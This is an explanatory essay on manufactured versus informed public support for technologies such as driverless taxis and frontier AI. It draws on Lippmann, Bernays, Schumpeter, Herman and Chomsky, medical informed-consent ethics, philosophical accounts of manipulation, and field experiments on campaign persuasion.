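# Can public support for a technology be manufactured, and how can informed support be told from manufactured support?

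## What manufactured support means

Manufactured support is apparent public backing for a product, policy or company that an interested party has produced by faking it or by deceiving the people who give it. In many disputes over new technology, a company, campaign group or government cites polls, letters or petitions as proof of public support, and its opponents reply that the support is not real. "Not real" can mean several things, and evidence that would prove one may be irrelevant to another.

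Suppose a city council has to decide whether a company may run driverless taxis. A shopkeeper goes to a public meeting, hears an engineer from the company debate a spokesman for the taxi drivers, and leaves in favour. A man who cycles to work is also in favour, because of the company's leaflet on safety. The company knows that its cars have trouble detecting bicycles at dusk but left this out of the leaflet, and he would have opposed the taxis if he had known. The council also has a letter of support in the name of a retired teacher who has never seen it. A contractor working for the company took her name from a mailing list.

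On paper, all three are supporters. The teacher's letter is *fabricated support*, which is an expression of support whose author does not exist, did not consent, or took secret payment for it. There may be nobody who holds the opinion in the letter. The cyclist's is *induced support*. He holds his opinion sincerely, but the company produced it by withholding a fact that would have changed it. Outright deception and hidden influence can also induce support. *Manufactured support* covers both cases. It does not cover the shopkeeper. The company set out to persuade her, paid the engineer who did it and gained from the result, but she knew who was talking and what he wanted, and she heard the other side. A definition that included her support would also have to include the support won by every successful election campaign.

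Induced support is harder to prove than people who allege it tend to assume, because its definition includes a counterfactual. The cyclist's neighbour read the same leaflet, never cycles, and would want the taxis whatever they did to bicycles. The company hid the same fact from both, but it induced only the cyclist's support. An internal memo showing that a company hid something is therefore good evidence of bad conduct, but it is incomplete evidence of manufactured support until someone finds out what people would have thought had they known.

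Support can also be ignorant without being manufactured. Many people like or dislike a technology because of a vague impression that nobody planted. *Informed support* requires an adequate grasp of the relevant facts and opposing arguments, as well as freedom from deception and pressure. Philosophers disagree about how much grasp is adequate and where persuasion becomes manipulation. The same distinctions apply to opposition, which would also be manufactured if, for example, the taxi drivers forged letters.

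### Three things a campaign may be after

The forged letter may change the vote if councillors take it as a sign of what their voters want, even though it will not change what anybody in the city thinks about taxis. A campaign can aim at what people think or at what officials believe people think, and it can succeed at one without succeeding at the other.

It can also target *institutional backing*, meaning the support of staff, experts, charities, the press or officials rather than the general public. Suppose the taxi company gives money to a charity for blind people, and the charity then endorses the scheme. Public opinion may not have changed, and the councillors may know this, but they can now cite a respected ally. The endorsement could also be sincere, since blind people have obvious reasons to want such taxis.

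Arguments about manufactured support often confuse changing public opinion with misleading officials about it. A company may have misled officials even if a poll shows that public opinion never changed, and forged letters are not evidence that anyone changed their mind.

### Lippmann and Dewey

The phrase "manufacture of consent" goes back to the American journalist Walter Lippmann, in *Public Opinion* (1922). Lippmann argued that citizens can't see most of the things they have opinions about. They respond to a picture of the world, which he called a "pseudo-environment", but their actions have consequences in the real world. Whoever supplies the picture therefore has a good deal of power. Lippmann thought that the leaders of any established organisation start with an advantage because they have the papers in their offices, were at the meetings, and control access to the facts. "Every official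 is in some degree a censor", he wrote, because nobody can keep a fact back, or forget to mention it, without some notion of what the public ought to know.

Walter Lippmann thought that leaders could manufacture consent without bad intent. Even a sincere leader who consults people about a complicated matter, he argued, will get agreement from many who lack the time or background to understand the choice. Creating consent was an old art, but he thought in 1922 that psychological research and modern communications had given it a new technique, based on analysis instead of rule of thumb.

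Lippmann was uneasy about the manufacture of consent he described, and people have long disagreed about whether he was also recommending it. The linguist and political writer Noam Chomsky has often cited him as an advocate of managing the public from above. The sociologists Lang and Lang (2004), in *Noam Chomsky and the Manufacture of Consent for American Foreign Policy*, objected that this overlooked Lippmann's worry about propaganda and his search for ways in which public opinion could still be effective. They also checked a favourite quotation from his later book *The Phantom Public*, in which Lippmann wanted the public "put in its place" to spare individuals the stampede of "a bewildered herd". They found that a website of notes to Chomsky's work had dropped the words "so that it may exercise its own powers". In an addendum to *Reply to Kurt and Gladys Engel Lang* (Herman and Chomsky,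 2004), Chomsky answered that he had nothing to do with the website and had discussed Lippmann's account of propaganda prominently. He added that the Langs had themselves dropped the phrase "but no less and perhaps even more", which returns the emphasis to protecting individuals from the herd.

With both phrases restored, the sentence partly supports each side. The Langs seem to have the better case on *Public Opinion*, since the passage about consent reads as a warning that democratic theory has fallen behind the facts, and nobody could use it as a manual. Still, Lippmann was comfortable with a fairly small role for the public. Discussing consultations in which many people agree without grasping the choice, he remarked that no one can ask for more.

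The philosopher John Dewey asked for more in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He accepted most of the diagnosis, agreeing that the public was disoriented, that political and corporate interests could steer it easily, and that the world had grown too interconnected for anyone to follow. But he rejected the remedy of relying on experts. He argued that a class of experts loses touch with the needs it is supposed to serve and acquires interests of its own. The person wearing the shoe knows that it pinches, and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. Dewey thought citizens need to be able to judge how the results of investigations bear on their common concerns, even if they lack the skill to investigate themselves. No one could say how well they would do this, he thought, while secrecy and propaganda kept the results from them. His view is partly an article of faith, but it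 is also a prediction that one can test by giving ordinary people the facts and the arguments and seeing what they do with them.

### Bernays and Schumpeter

Edward Bernays, a founder of American public relations, was less worried about manufacturing support. According to the abstract of his *Manipulating Public Opinion* (1928), a manipulator who teaches the public how to ask for what it wants is protecting it against his own possible aggressiveness. In *The Engineering of Consent* (1947), he recommended the practice outright and called it "the very essence of the democratic process". He meant "engineering" roughly as a bridge-builder would. The practitioner adds up the money, staff and time available, learns the subject thoroughly, sets exact goals, and researches the public to find out what moves it. He then works through group leaders, such as clergy, union officials and the heads of medical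 associations. Interviewing them reveals what they believe and whether they might run campaigns of their own. Above all, he creates news by staging events unusual enough that the press will report them to people who were not there.

Much of this is open persuasion that a charity raising money to fight tuberculosis could use with a clear conscience. But Bernays also observed that a leader need not be visible or even audible to his audience, and this is where open persuasion can become hidden influence. He knew that demagogues could use the tools as successfully as anyone else, and that people who did not deserve good will could win it and keep it "long enough to do a lot of damage". As a safeguard, he relied on practitioners to follow their consciences and turn away clients they considered antisocial.

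Bernays distinguished good engineering of consent from bad by its purpose. That is not much help in a dispute over a technology, because each side believes its own goal is the socially constructive one. Definitions based on method, such as whether anyone lied, hid or forged anything, at least give the two sides a standard they could agree on before they agree about the technology.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter drew a much bleaker conclusion from similar observations in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He wrote that groups "with an ax to grind" can shape and, within very wide limits, even create the will of the people, so that what we find in politics is largely "a manufactured will". He compared the process to commercial advertising, which also uses repeated assertion and pleasant associations, but noted that shoppers can test what they buy. A picture of a pretty girl will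 not sell a bad cigarette for ever, because smokers find out that it is bad, and shoppers are hard to fool about food and household goods for the same reason. Voters cannot try out a war or a treaty at their leisure, and even afterwards its effects are hard to judge. Schumpeter also saw that support can be manufactured without falsehood. He called selective information, even when correct, "an attempt to lie by speaking the truth", which describes the leaflet that won over the cyclist.

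Schumpeter was also describing the manufacture of a popular will, not recommending it, and he thought that perfectly honourable people did it. He used the description to argue against the classical theory of democracy, in which the people decide issues and elect representatives to carry out their decisions. He replaced that theory with one in which would-be leaders compete for votes.

Schumpeter conceded in a footnote that genuine wants are themselves the product of earlier influences, including propaganda, and that the line between genuine and manufactured will is difficult and "cannot be applied in all cases". Shoemakers helped create the desire for shoes, but it is still a real desire. If outside influence were enough to make an opinion manufactured, every opinion would be, and the term would be useless. This is a good reason to define manufactured support by deception, hidden influence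 and withheld facts rather than by the origins of an opinion. Schumpeter based his claim about "very wide limits" on general observation rather than measurement, so experiments are needed to find out how far a campaign can move people.

### Herman and Chomsky, and the reader who is not convinced

By 1988 the phrase had become an indictment. Herman and Chomsky (1988), in *Manufacturing Consent*, condemned the American press for serving government and corporate interests, and set out a "propaganda model" to explain how this could happen in a country without formal censorship. News, on their account, passes through five filters:

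1. Ownership: the dominant outlets are large, profit-seeking firms with very wealthy owners.
2. Advertising, which supplies most of their income.
3. Sourcing: reporters rely on government, business, and experts whom government and business fund and approve.
4. "Flak", meaning complaints, lawsuits and other pressure that discipline an outlet after the fact.
5. Anticommunism, as a shared creed that marks some views as out of bounds.

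The filters can work without anyone conspiring. Herman and Chomsky illustrate the ownership filter with the British radical press, which reached a national working-class readership in the early nineteenth century and survived libel prosecutions and special taxes, but not the rising cost of publishing. Starting a national weekly in 1837 cost less than £1,000. By 1867 a new London daily needed an estimated £50,000, and the *Sunday Express*, launched in 1918, spent over £2 million before it broke even. Herman and Chomsky argue that journalists inside such a system can be entirely honest and still find it natural to print what suits the system.

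Herman and Chomsky's evidence consists mostly of paired cases. For instance, they compared coverage of the murder of one priest in communist Poland with coverage of the murders of 100 religious victims in Latin American states allied with the United States. Lang and Lang granted that the filters exist and that American media treated friends and enemies differently, but complained that Chomsky had picked his cases to make a political point. Herman and Chomsky replied that anyone could check their tables and coding. The pairs are fairly strong evidence of slanted foreign news, but the Langs were right that they are weaker support for a theory of the press in general.

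The more damaging objection concerns the word "consent", because we cannot learn what readers come to believe from an account of what the press prints. LibreTexts' *Critiques and Limitations of the Propaganda Model* says that studies of media production in general tend to obscure the many ways in which audiences interpret what they read. Two critics, the media scholar Daniel Hallin and the historian Walter LaFeber, pointed out that many Americans went on opposing the Reagan administration's policy in Central America despite the coverage.

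Herman replied in *The Propaganda Model Revisited* (Monthly Review, 1996) that the model had always been about "media behavior and performance, not media effects", though he conceded that he and Chomsky might have made this clearer. He also gave an example that supports the critics' case. During the debate over the North American Free Trade Agreement, he wrote, polls kept showing substantial majorities against it while news and opinion columns leaned heavily in favour.

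That reply defends the model but undermines the title. If the public stayed opposed, the press had not manufactured its consent, whatever it had printed. Herman's next point is more useful. He thought the strength of the American system is that it can mobilise an elite consensus, give the *appearance* of democratic consent, and leave the general public confused or apathetic enough for elite programmes to go ahead. On this account, those programmes rely mainly on institutional backing and the appearance of popular support, and the public need not be won over.

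### Why AI raises the question sharply

Schumpeter's cigarette example also helps explain the case of AI. Someone who uses a chatbot every day learns whether it drafts letters well, but she learns very little about whether the company tested its next system properly, what the tests found, or which results it withheld. Few people can check claims about *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and the companies that build those systems hold most of the relevant facts. This is an *information asymmetry*, meaning that the party seeking support knows things that the people it asks do not. Lippmann wrote about officials choosing "what facts, in what setting, in what guise" the public may know, but his description fits an AI company about as well. Large sums are also going into persuasion, including campaign spending in the 2026 US elections. This doesn't show that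 support for any AI company is manufactured, but it does mean that a company could induce support by saying nothing, and that an honest company would have trouble proving it had not. A company's opponents could also take advantage of the asymmetry, since voters are no better able to check frightening claims about an unreleased system than reassuring ones.

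## What makes support informed

Medicine has the most developed account of what makes consent valid. A surgeon may not normally operate on a conscious adult who has not agreed, and for about half a century doctors, courts and philosophers have argued over how much patients must know, and how free they must be, for their agreement to count. Much of that argument also applies to a public deciding about a technology, and the parts that don't apply are informative too.

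### From the patient to the public

The philosopher Tom Beauchamp and the bioethicist Ruth Faden, who did much to shape the modern doctrine of informed consent, list the five elements that writers on medical ethics usually give: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself (*Informed Consent*, 1995). They argue that nobody could obtain consent if it required "full disclosure and complete understanding", and that it would mean nothing if it required only a signature. They also cite a 1982 survey that asked American physicians what "informed consent" meant to them. Only 26 percent gave an answer related to the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment. Most seem to have thought that explaining the treatment was enough to obtain consent. A company makes the same mistake when it publishes a safety report and treats that as public consent.

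Since nobody can disclose everything, someone has to choose which facts matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes three legal standards for disclosure: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable person would find pertinent, and what this particular patient would find pertinent given her own, perhaps unusual, values. The third is unworkable for a whole city because residents care about different facts. In the driverless-taxi dispute, the cyclist needed to know how the taxis handled bicycles at dusk, which didn't matter to his neighbour. The customary standard would let the industry decide what voters hear. That leaves the reasonable person's standard, plus open access to everything else so that a cyclists' club can look up what its members need. The philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argue for something like this even in medicine.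 In their view, giving patients who suspect abuse ready access to the information is enough to deter abuse and restore trust.

Patients can validly consent to an experimental drug whose side effects nobody has yet discovered. By the same reasoning, a company is not withholding information when it doesn't know about a risk. It should still tell people if it has not looked for risks.

People may misunderstand even a full disclosure. Those who join drug trials often overestimate what the trial will do for them and forget that its purpose is to produce scientific knowledge. This error is called the "therapeutic misconception". Residents could make a similar mistake about a pilot taxi scheme whose main purpose is to collect driving data. Philosophers disagree about whether consent is valid when a patient had a fair chance to understand and didn't. It is hard to require more than that fair chance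 from the public. One vote almost never decides anything, so busy people have little reason to spend an evening studying the safety record of taxis, and most will rely on the judgement of a party, newspaper or charity they trust. This can be a sensible way to reach an opinion, provided the source is as independent as it looks.

Voluntariness is easier to transfer to public support. Philosophers usually define coercion as getting a person's agreement by threatening to leave her seriously worse off than she is now or than she is entitled to be. A manager who hints that staff had better sign a letter to the council is close to coercing them, even if he never says what will happen if they refuse. Doctors who recruit their own patients for a study have the same problem, because patients may fear worse care if they decline.

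It is different if the taxi company offers the city something, such as a new library. Some practitioners worry about "undue inducement", an offer so attractive that it clouds judgement, but philosophers tend to think this is rarer than those practitioners assume. A lack of good alternatives doesn't make agreement involuntary either. A rich patient whose only hope is one very unpleasant drug can still consent to it, and a poor city with no other way to get a library can still want the deal.

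The comparison between patients and citizens began as an argument against democracy. Plato wrote that just as a sick man must go to the physician, whoever wants to be governed must go to the person who is able to govern. A standard reply uses a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has a right answer, and each voter, judging independently, has the same probability *p* of finding it. If *p* is above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. With *p* = 0.55, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9 percent of the time.

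The theorem also works in reverse. If *p* is 0.45, the majority of 1,001 is right less than one time in a thousand. A campaign that misleads most of the city can push *p* below one half, and it also makes people err together instead of independently. So anyone who defends majority rule on Condorcet's grounds has a particular reason to worry about manufactured support. (Questions of value may have no right answer, and the theorem does not apply to those.)

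The remaining element is authorisation. Beauchamp and Faden distinguish two meanings of "informed consent". In the first, a person who substantially understands something, and is substantially free of other people's control, intentionally authorises it. In the second, consent is whatever the institution's rules accept as valid. A thoughtful sixteen-year-old may give the first kind without having the legal power to give the second. Politics often has one without the other. An election gives a mayor authority over taxis even if the voters knew nothing about taxis. Residents chosen at random for a deliberative poll, who have heard both sides, may know a great deal but have no authority. Beauchamp and Faden add that people must understand that they are authorising something. Someone who answers a pollster's question or downloads an app doesn't think she is giving a company permission to carry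 out its plans, so she has not authorised them.

The analogy fails because a patient can refuse an operation, while a resident who says no to the taxis gets them anyway if 60 percent of the city wants them. The losing 40 percent may include most of the cyclists. Hardly anyone thinks this is wrong in general. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consent notes, changes to traffic rules can affect accident rates on a large scale, and we do not ask each citizen to agree to them. But a patient's consent makes it permissible to do something to her that would otherwise be an assault, and a majority, however well informed, cannot give that kind of permission on behalf of the minority. A patient can also withdraw her consent before the operation, which a voter cannot do after voting.

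Informed support is therefore good evidence of what a public wants, and it gives officials a reason to act, but it doesn't show whether the policy is fair to those who lose. The medical doctrine's sliding scale, at least, still applies here. The need for robust consent grows with the risk, the size of the impact and the amount of disagreement about values. It also grows the more "conflicted and unsupervised" the practitioner is, so it is especially great when a company tests its own products and profits if they pass.

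### What counts as manipulation

Beauchamp and Faden require that influences that "engineer the outcome" not control the patient's agreement. Bernays used the verb "engineer" with approval. Applying this requirement means distinguishing influences that engineer an outcome from those that merely inform it, and philosophers have not agreed on how to do that.

According to one account, manipulation bypasses the target's reason. The classic example is a subliminal message urging cinema audiences to drink Coke, though such messages probably don't work as people imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised in 2026) explains why this account is hard to turn into a definition. If manipulation has to bypass deliberation completely, guilt trips and exaggerated sales talk don't qualify, since the target still thinks about what to do. If any non-rational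 influence is enough, showing someone a graphic picture of a smoker's lungs and wearing a suit to a job interview are both manipulative.

Robert Noggle's account, which *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes as the most influential view, treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. In a 1996 paper, Noggle argued that beliefs, desires and emotions can fall short of certain standards. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short in one of these ways. Shakespeare's Iago does this to Othello by giving him false beliefs, groundless suspicions and unwarranted jealousy.

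Noggle judges the attempt by the manipulator's own standards, while others, such as the philosopher Jason Hanna, prefer objective ones. The difference matters in politics because a campaigner who sincerely spreads a false alarm about driverless taxis is not manipulating anyone on Noggle's version, though his listeners end up just as wrong. Nagging and peer pressure are also hard to explain on the trickery account, since they need not involve any trick. In 2025 Noggle widened the account to cover them by counting giving in against one's own better judgement as another kind of mistake.

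The third account is about secrecy. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. A companion paper, *Online Manipulation* (2019), cites journalists' finding that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". A girl who sees such an advert knows it is an advert, but she doesn't know why it appeared just then and could not easily find out. Nagging is a problem for this view too, because people notice when they are being nagged. Some philosophers have suggested that only the manipulator's *intention* needs to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide that either.

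These accounts come apart in useful ways when we apply them to the methods that campaigns use most.

The first case is a truthful but one-sided advertisement. The taxi company puts up posters announcing that its cars have driven a million miles without killing anyone. Human drivers also cover many millions of miles for each death, so this is very little evidence about how safe the cars are. The poster doesn't bypass reason, since the reader is reasoning from a fact, and its influence isn't hidden, since the company's name is on it and everyone knows what posters are for. On the trickery account, the poster is a trick if the company expects readers to conclude, falsely, that its cars are safer than human drivers. If it had said only, and truthfully, that the taxis will be cheap, there would be no trick, even though it leaves out everything bad about them.

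How much harm the poster does depends on whether others can answer it. Accident rates for human drivers are public, so the taxi drivers' association can respond with its own poster. It cannot do the same about bicycles at dusk, because only the company has those test results. Open argument can correct a one-sided selection of facts that both sides have, but it can do little when one side withholds a fact.

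Suppose a woman whose son was killed by a drunk driver speaks in favour of the taxis at the public meeting, and half the room is in tears. She has hidden nothing, and her speech bypasses reason only in the loose sense that also covers the picture of the smoker's lungs. On the trickery account, we have to ask whether the emotion suits the situation, and it seems to if the taxis really would take drunk drivers off the road. That question is much harder in other cases. Much of the dispute over advanced AI is about whether fear is an appropriate response to it, so neither side can use the inappropriateness of the other's emotions as neutral evidence of manipulation. A usable test of informed support should not count openly emotional appeals as manipulation, and should treat any false claims in them like other false claims.

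The hardest of the three cases is a true post by a secretly paid author. Suppose the company pays a popular cycling blogger to write, accurately, that he rode beside the taxis for a month and they always gave him plenty of room. The hidden-influence account handles this case best, at least in the version about hidden intentions, because his readers know he is trying to persuade them but not on whose behalf. The trickery account can support the same verdict indirectly. What the readers believe about the taxis is true, but they wrongly believe the blogger is independent, and they rely on that belief when deciding how much weight to give his story. They would probably give it less if they knew the company had approached twenty bloggers and paid the one who had a good experience.

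The post is fabricated support, but the company induced support only in readers who would have thought differently if they had known about the money.

No single account gives a sensible answer in all three cases. The philosopher Anne Barnhill has suggested that in practice we can often do without a definition and ask whether the specific feature that prompted the charge of manipulation is objectionable. This seems right for public disputes, because people can check and argue about claims such as "the company hid the test results" or "the company paid the blogger", while "the company manipulated the city" mostly leads to an argument about what "manipulated" means.

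### When power produces its own support

Hidden facts and hidden payments are objectionable partly because they make support look like independent evidence when it isn't. The British philosopher Bernard Williams turned a similar thought into what he called the critical theory principle. He was writing about states, and held that when people accept a state's case for its own power, their acceptance "does not count" if that same coercive power produced it. The political theorist Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, reconstructs the reasoning, which goes roughly as follows:

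1. There is a difference between governing people and merely terrorising them. A state that claims a right to obedience owes each of its subjects a justification that they can accept.
2. Their acceptance shows that the justification is a good one only if they have some genuine reason for it, apart from the state's power over them.
3. If that power alone produced their acceptance, for example through indoctrination in compulsory schools, they have no such reason. The state is vouching for itself, and the justification is circular.
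4. Acceptance of that kind therefore does nothing to justify the state's power.

A taxi company can't coerce residents as a state can, but it controls facts they need, and the argument still works if we replace coercion with that kind of control. Suppose residents trust the company to test its own cars only because it has concealed the tests that went badly. The company can't then cite their trust as a reason to leave it in charge of testing. Williams might not have objected to this extension. Aytac notes that the principle seems to cover many more kinds of power than the state's in Williams's earlier book, *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002).

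The obvious objection, which Schumpeter faced, is that every belief has causes, and these usually include powerful people and institutions. A child believes that seven times eight is fifty-six because a teacher with power over her told her so, but this doesn't discredit the belief.

Williams wrote that if you discover that the *sole* reason you accept some moral claim is that somebody's power made you accept it, you "will have no reason to go on accepting it". The word "sole" matters, because the child can discover everything about her schooling and still check her answer by counting out seven rows of eight. A belief can therefore have causes and still pass the test, as long as the person would go on holding it once she knew what they were. The shopkeeper and the cyclist's neighbour would keep their opinions, but the cyclist would not.

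Aytac argues instead that the principle rules out too much. Some citizens may accept their state because its power over *other* people has become part of their identity. The principle disqualifies their acceptance because the state's power helped to produce it, yet nobody has dominated or coerced these citizens. Aytac concludes that Williams's principle is about the quality of people's reasons and is the wrong tool for identifying domination. This is a serious objection to Williams's theory of the state, but it is much less of a problem when judging whether support is informed, since that depends on the quality of people's reasons.

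The test has a weakness because people sometimes drop a sound belief when they dislike where it came from. A reader who learns that the company paid the cycling blogger may decide, out of annoyance, that the taxis are dangerous. Her opinion is informed only once she has heard about both the payment and how the taxis actually behave near bicycles, and has had some time to calm down.

### Preferences that campaigners help to make

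Williams's test looks for support that power did not create on its own. The political theorist Lisa Disch doubts that we should expect citizens to have political preferences before anyone tries to represent them. *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (Disch, 2011) describes a "dilemma of democratic competence". Researchers expect a healthy democracy to respond to what citizens want, but they keep finding that what citizens want depends on the context, including how politicians and campaigners present the issue. If leaders shape the preferences that they then respond to, democracy starts to look like leaders responding to themselves. Disch gives up the expectation that preferences come before representation, and she blames the dilemma on what scholars demand of democracy rather than on defects in mass politics.

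In Lisa Disch's "mobilization" view, representatives help to create the groups they speak for. Before the taxi company arrived, nobody in the city had a preference about driverless taxis, and people with poor eyesight may never have thought of themselves as a group with a stake in road policy. A charity that writes to them, explains what the taxis could do and asks them to come to the meeting is partly creating the opinion it then reports to the council. It would be strange to call that opinion fake. In an interview for Democracy Paradox, *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), Disch described a tension between wanting to control representatives and wanting them to be creative. Representatives we control are only delegates who do what we would have done, but creative ones may bring out things in us that we did not know were there.

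So an opinion is not discredited merely because an organised campaign created it. This rules out one of the most common arguments in such disputes, that nobody cared about an issue until some well-funded group told them to. The same argument would have discredited many movements that most people now admire.

If every constituency is made, as Disch holds, it is not obvious what would be wrong with making one by deceit. Her own standard, which she calls "reflexivity", applies to the whole system of representation instead of to each opinion. Roughly, a system is more legitimate the more it draws out objections from the people represented and takes account of them. The charity passes easily if blind residents who distrust the taxis can say at the same meeting that it does not speak for them. Reflexivity therefore supports requiring people to hear opposing arguments, but it is less useful against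 concealment, because people cannot object to something they don't know about.

### Power over what people want

The sociologist Steven Lukes was more worried about the power to shape preferences. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), he argued that political scientists had looked for power mainly in who wins open disagreements, where it is easiest to see. Others had pointed out that a powerful group can also keep an issue off the agenda, so that it never comes to a vote. Lukes added a "third dimension" of power, the ability to shape what people notice and want so that they never form a grievance.

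One of his main examples was Matthew Crenson's research on two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary, which U.S. Steel had founded and still dominated, did not pass one until 1962. Crenson found that the company had hardly needed to lobby, because its reputation for power kept the subject from coming up. The case does not quite establish the third dimension. Some people in Gary may have learned not to mind the smoke, which would be a change in their preferences, but others may have hated it and thought that complaining was pointless.

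Critics have long accused this line of thought of paternalism. Saying that people suffer from "false consciousness", the Marxist term for a mistaken view of one's own interests, seems to require an observer who knows their interests better than they do. The claim is also suspiciously convenient, because any side that loses a vote can say the majority didn't know what was good for it, and nothing the majority says could prove otherwise. Supporters and opponents of AI companies could equally say this about each other.

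In the 2005 edition of his book, Lukes replied that the idea requires only that some people have the power to mislead others, not that anyone has privileged access to the truth. This is a good reply, but it makes the theory more modest, because anyone who claims that a public has been misled then has to say who misled it, and about what. The people concerned are the best judges of whether it mattered, once they know the truth. Asking the cyclist what he thinks of the taxis now that he has seen the test results avoids the paternalism of telling him what he ought to think.

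A weakness of this approach is that it counts support as informed even when some influence has shaped people so thoroughly that they would endorse the influence after learning all about it. Lukes might say that power has worked best in exactly these cases. He could be right, but nobody has found a way to identify them without trusting an observer's opinion over that of the people observed. In a dispute over a technology, there is rarely an observer whom both sides would accept.

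### The conditions that remain

Five conditions survive these arguments. Support can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree, and they apply equally to opposition.

1. **Relevant facts are available.** People can find what a reasonable person would want to know before deciding, including unfavourable results that only the interested party has.
2. **There is no deception.** Nobody has lied to the supporters, or arranged true statements so that they would draw a false conclusion. Pressure, such as a hint about someone's job, spoils support in the same way.
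3. **Sources are visible.** People can tell who is speaking to them and who is paying.
4. **People have heard opposing arguments.** They have had a fair chance to hear the best case against their view from someone who believes it.
5. **The support would survive learning how it was produced.** The surest way to find out is to tell people and ask them again, which is roughly what a deliberative poll does. In a live dispute, such as one over a data centre, investigators usually have to rely on less direct evidence.

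## Experiments with advertisements, framing and canvassing

Schumpeter thought that interested groups could create the popular will within "very wide limits". Researchers can test this by sending a message to randomly chosen people and comparing them afterwards with people who did not get it. Most of these experiments use open persuasion, and support won that way is not manufactured. But a campaign that lies or hides its sponsor has to use the same leaflets, screens and doorsteps, so the results for honest campaigns give a rough idea of what a dishonest one could do. The estimate is rough because a dishonest campaign has more arguments to choose from.

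### Who hears a message and who accepts it

The best-known model of how messages change opinions comes from the American political scientist John Zaller. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, treated opinion change as two steps: a person has to receive a message, and then has to accept it. In its simplest form:

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, once received)

Paying attention to politics raises the first probability and lowers the second. Attentive people hear more, but they also know enough to notice when an argument conflicts with their party or their values. Suppose a taxi company advertises to residents who currently oppose its driverless taxis, with these invented probabilities:

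| Attention to politics | Receive the message | Accept it, once received | Change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% |

The moderately attentive move most, because they hear a fair amount of the campaign and can't easily resist it. This result depends on how many people the campaign reaches. If the company buys enough advertising to reach 60 percent of the inattentive, 90 percent of the middle group and 98 percent of the attentive, the last column becomes 48, 45 and 10 percent, and the least attentive move most.

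If 1,000 moderately attentive residents are evenly split and only the company campaigns, it wins over a quarter of its 500 opponents, and its support rises from 500 to 625. If the taxi drivers run an equally strong campaign, they win over a quarter of the company's 500 original supporters, and its support returns to 500. A poll would show no change, although 250 people have changed their minds. If the drivers can afford to reach only 20 percent of residents, they win over 50 people and the company finishes with 575. In this model, an advantage in money matters most when the other side has little money or doesn't campaign.

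In the chapter *Basic processes of "attitude change"* of his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, Zaller argues that people answer a survey question from whatever considerations come to mind at that moment, not from finished attitudes. In his account, a campaign changes the balance of those considerations, which is less dramatic than changing people's minds.

Zaller's best evidence was about the Vietnam War. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed American liberals became more favourable to the war while highly informed liberals turned against it. If people had simply reasoned from their liberal values, both groups should have moved in the same direction. The pattern makes sense if both groups heard the prominent pro-war message but only the highly informed heard the less prominent anti-war one.

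The model has done less well elsewhere. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested it on the 1988 Canadian election, which was mostly about a free-trade agreement with the United States, using interviews with about 80 voters on each of the campaign's 47 days. As Zaller's model predicts, politically aware voters were more likely to know where the parties stood: 65 percent of the most aware third did, compared with 30 percent of the least aware third. But among those who had received the messages, awareness did not strengthen the link between voters' general leanings and their opinion of the agreement. Among voters inclined to oppose the agreement, the estimated probability of supporting it fell over the campaign by 0.66 for the least aware and 0.55 for the most aware.

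Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that when parties argue hard about an issue, even voters who know little about politics can connect it to their own values if the messages reach them. They also complain that Zaller's predictions depend on a message's intensity and familiarity. Since nobody has defined either term precisely, a defender of Zaller's theory can adjust them after seeing the results.

In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) kept his core model but concluded that he had overstated how far leaders shape opinion. He said that his book had neglected opinions that elites cannot easily move, such as racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes. On abortion, some well-informed Americans switched parties when they disliked their own party's position. He was also troubled by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz's finding that voters adopt their party's positions on major issues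 but give those positions little weight when they vote. If that is right, some of the support that leaders produce appears in polls but has little effect on votes.

### Advertisements and doorstep conversations in real elections

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, collected 40 field experiments in which American campaigns had used mail, phone calls, canvassing, television or online advertising to win votes. A few were natural experiments rather than randomised trials. They added nine studies with Working America, a door-to-door canvassing group. Its canvassers gave voters about as much personal attention as a mass campaign can, asking each one which issue mattered most to her family and then explaining how the candidates' records related to it.

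In the earlier studies, contact within two months of a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55), or about one voter persuaded for every 800 contacted. At the top of that interval, it would be one in 175. The nine new studies averaged zero.

The experiments measure the effect of one more contact on people who have already heard plenty from both sides and who know which party each candidate belongs to, and that effect is close to nothing. Kalla and Broockman point out that this can't be fully explained by the two parties' messages cancelling out, as in the example of the 1,000 residents. The opposing campaign doesn't know which voters are in the treatment group, so it cannot send its replies only to them. Any reply reaches both groups equally and doesn't change the difference between them.

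Campaigns seem to do better earlier in the year, but only briefly. When researchers measured the effect of early contact immediately, it averaged about 2 points, or 3 without one discouraging set of trials. When they measured again later, the effect of one television campaign had fallen from 5.4 points to −0.2, and that of one set of mailed leaflets from 3.0 to −0.7. Only a few studies included a later measurement, but the early gain had not lasted in any of them.

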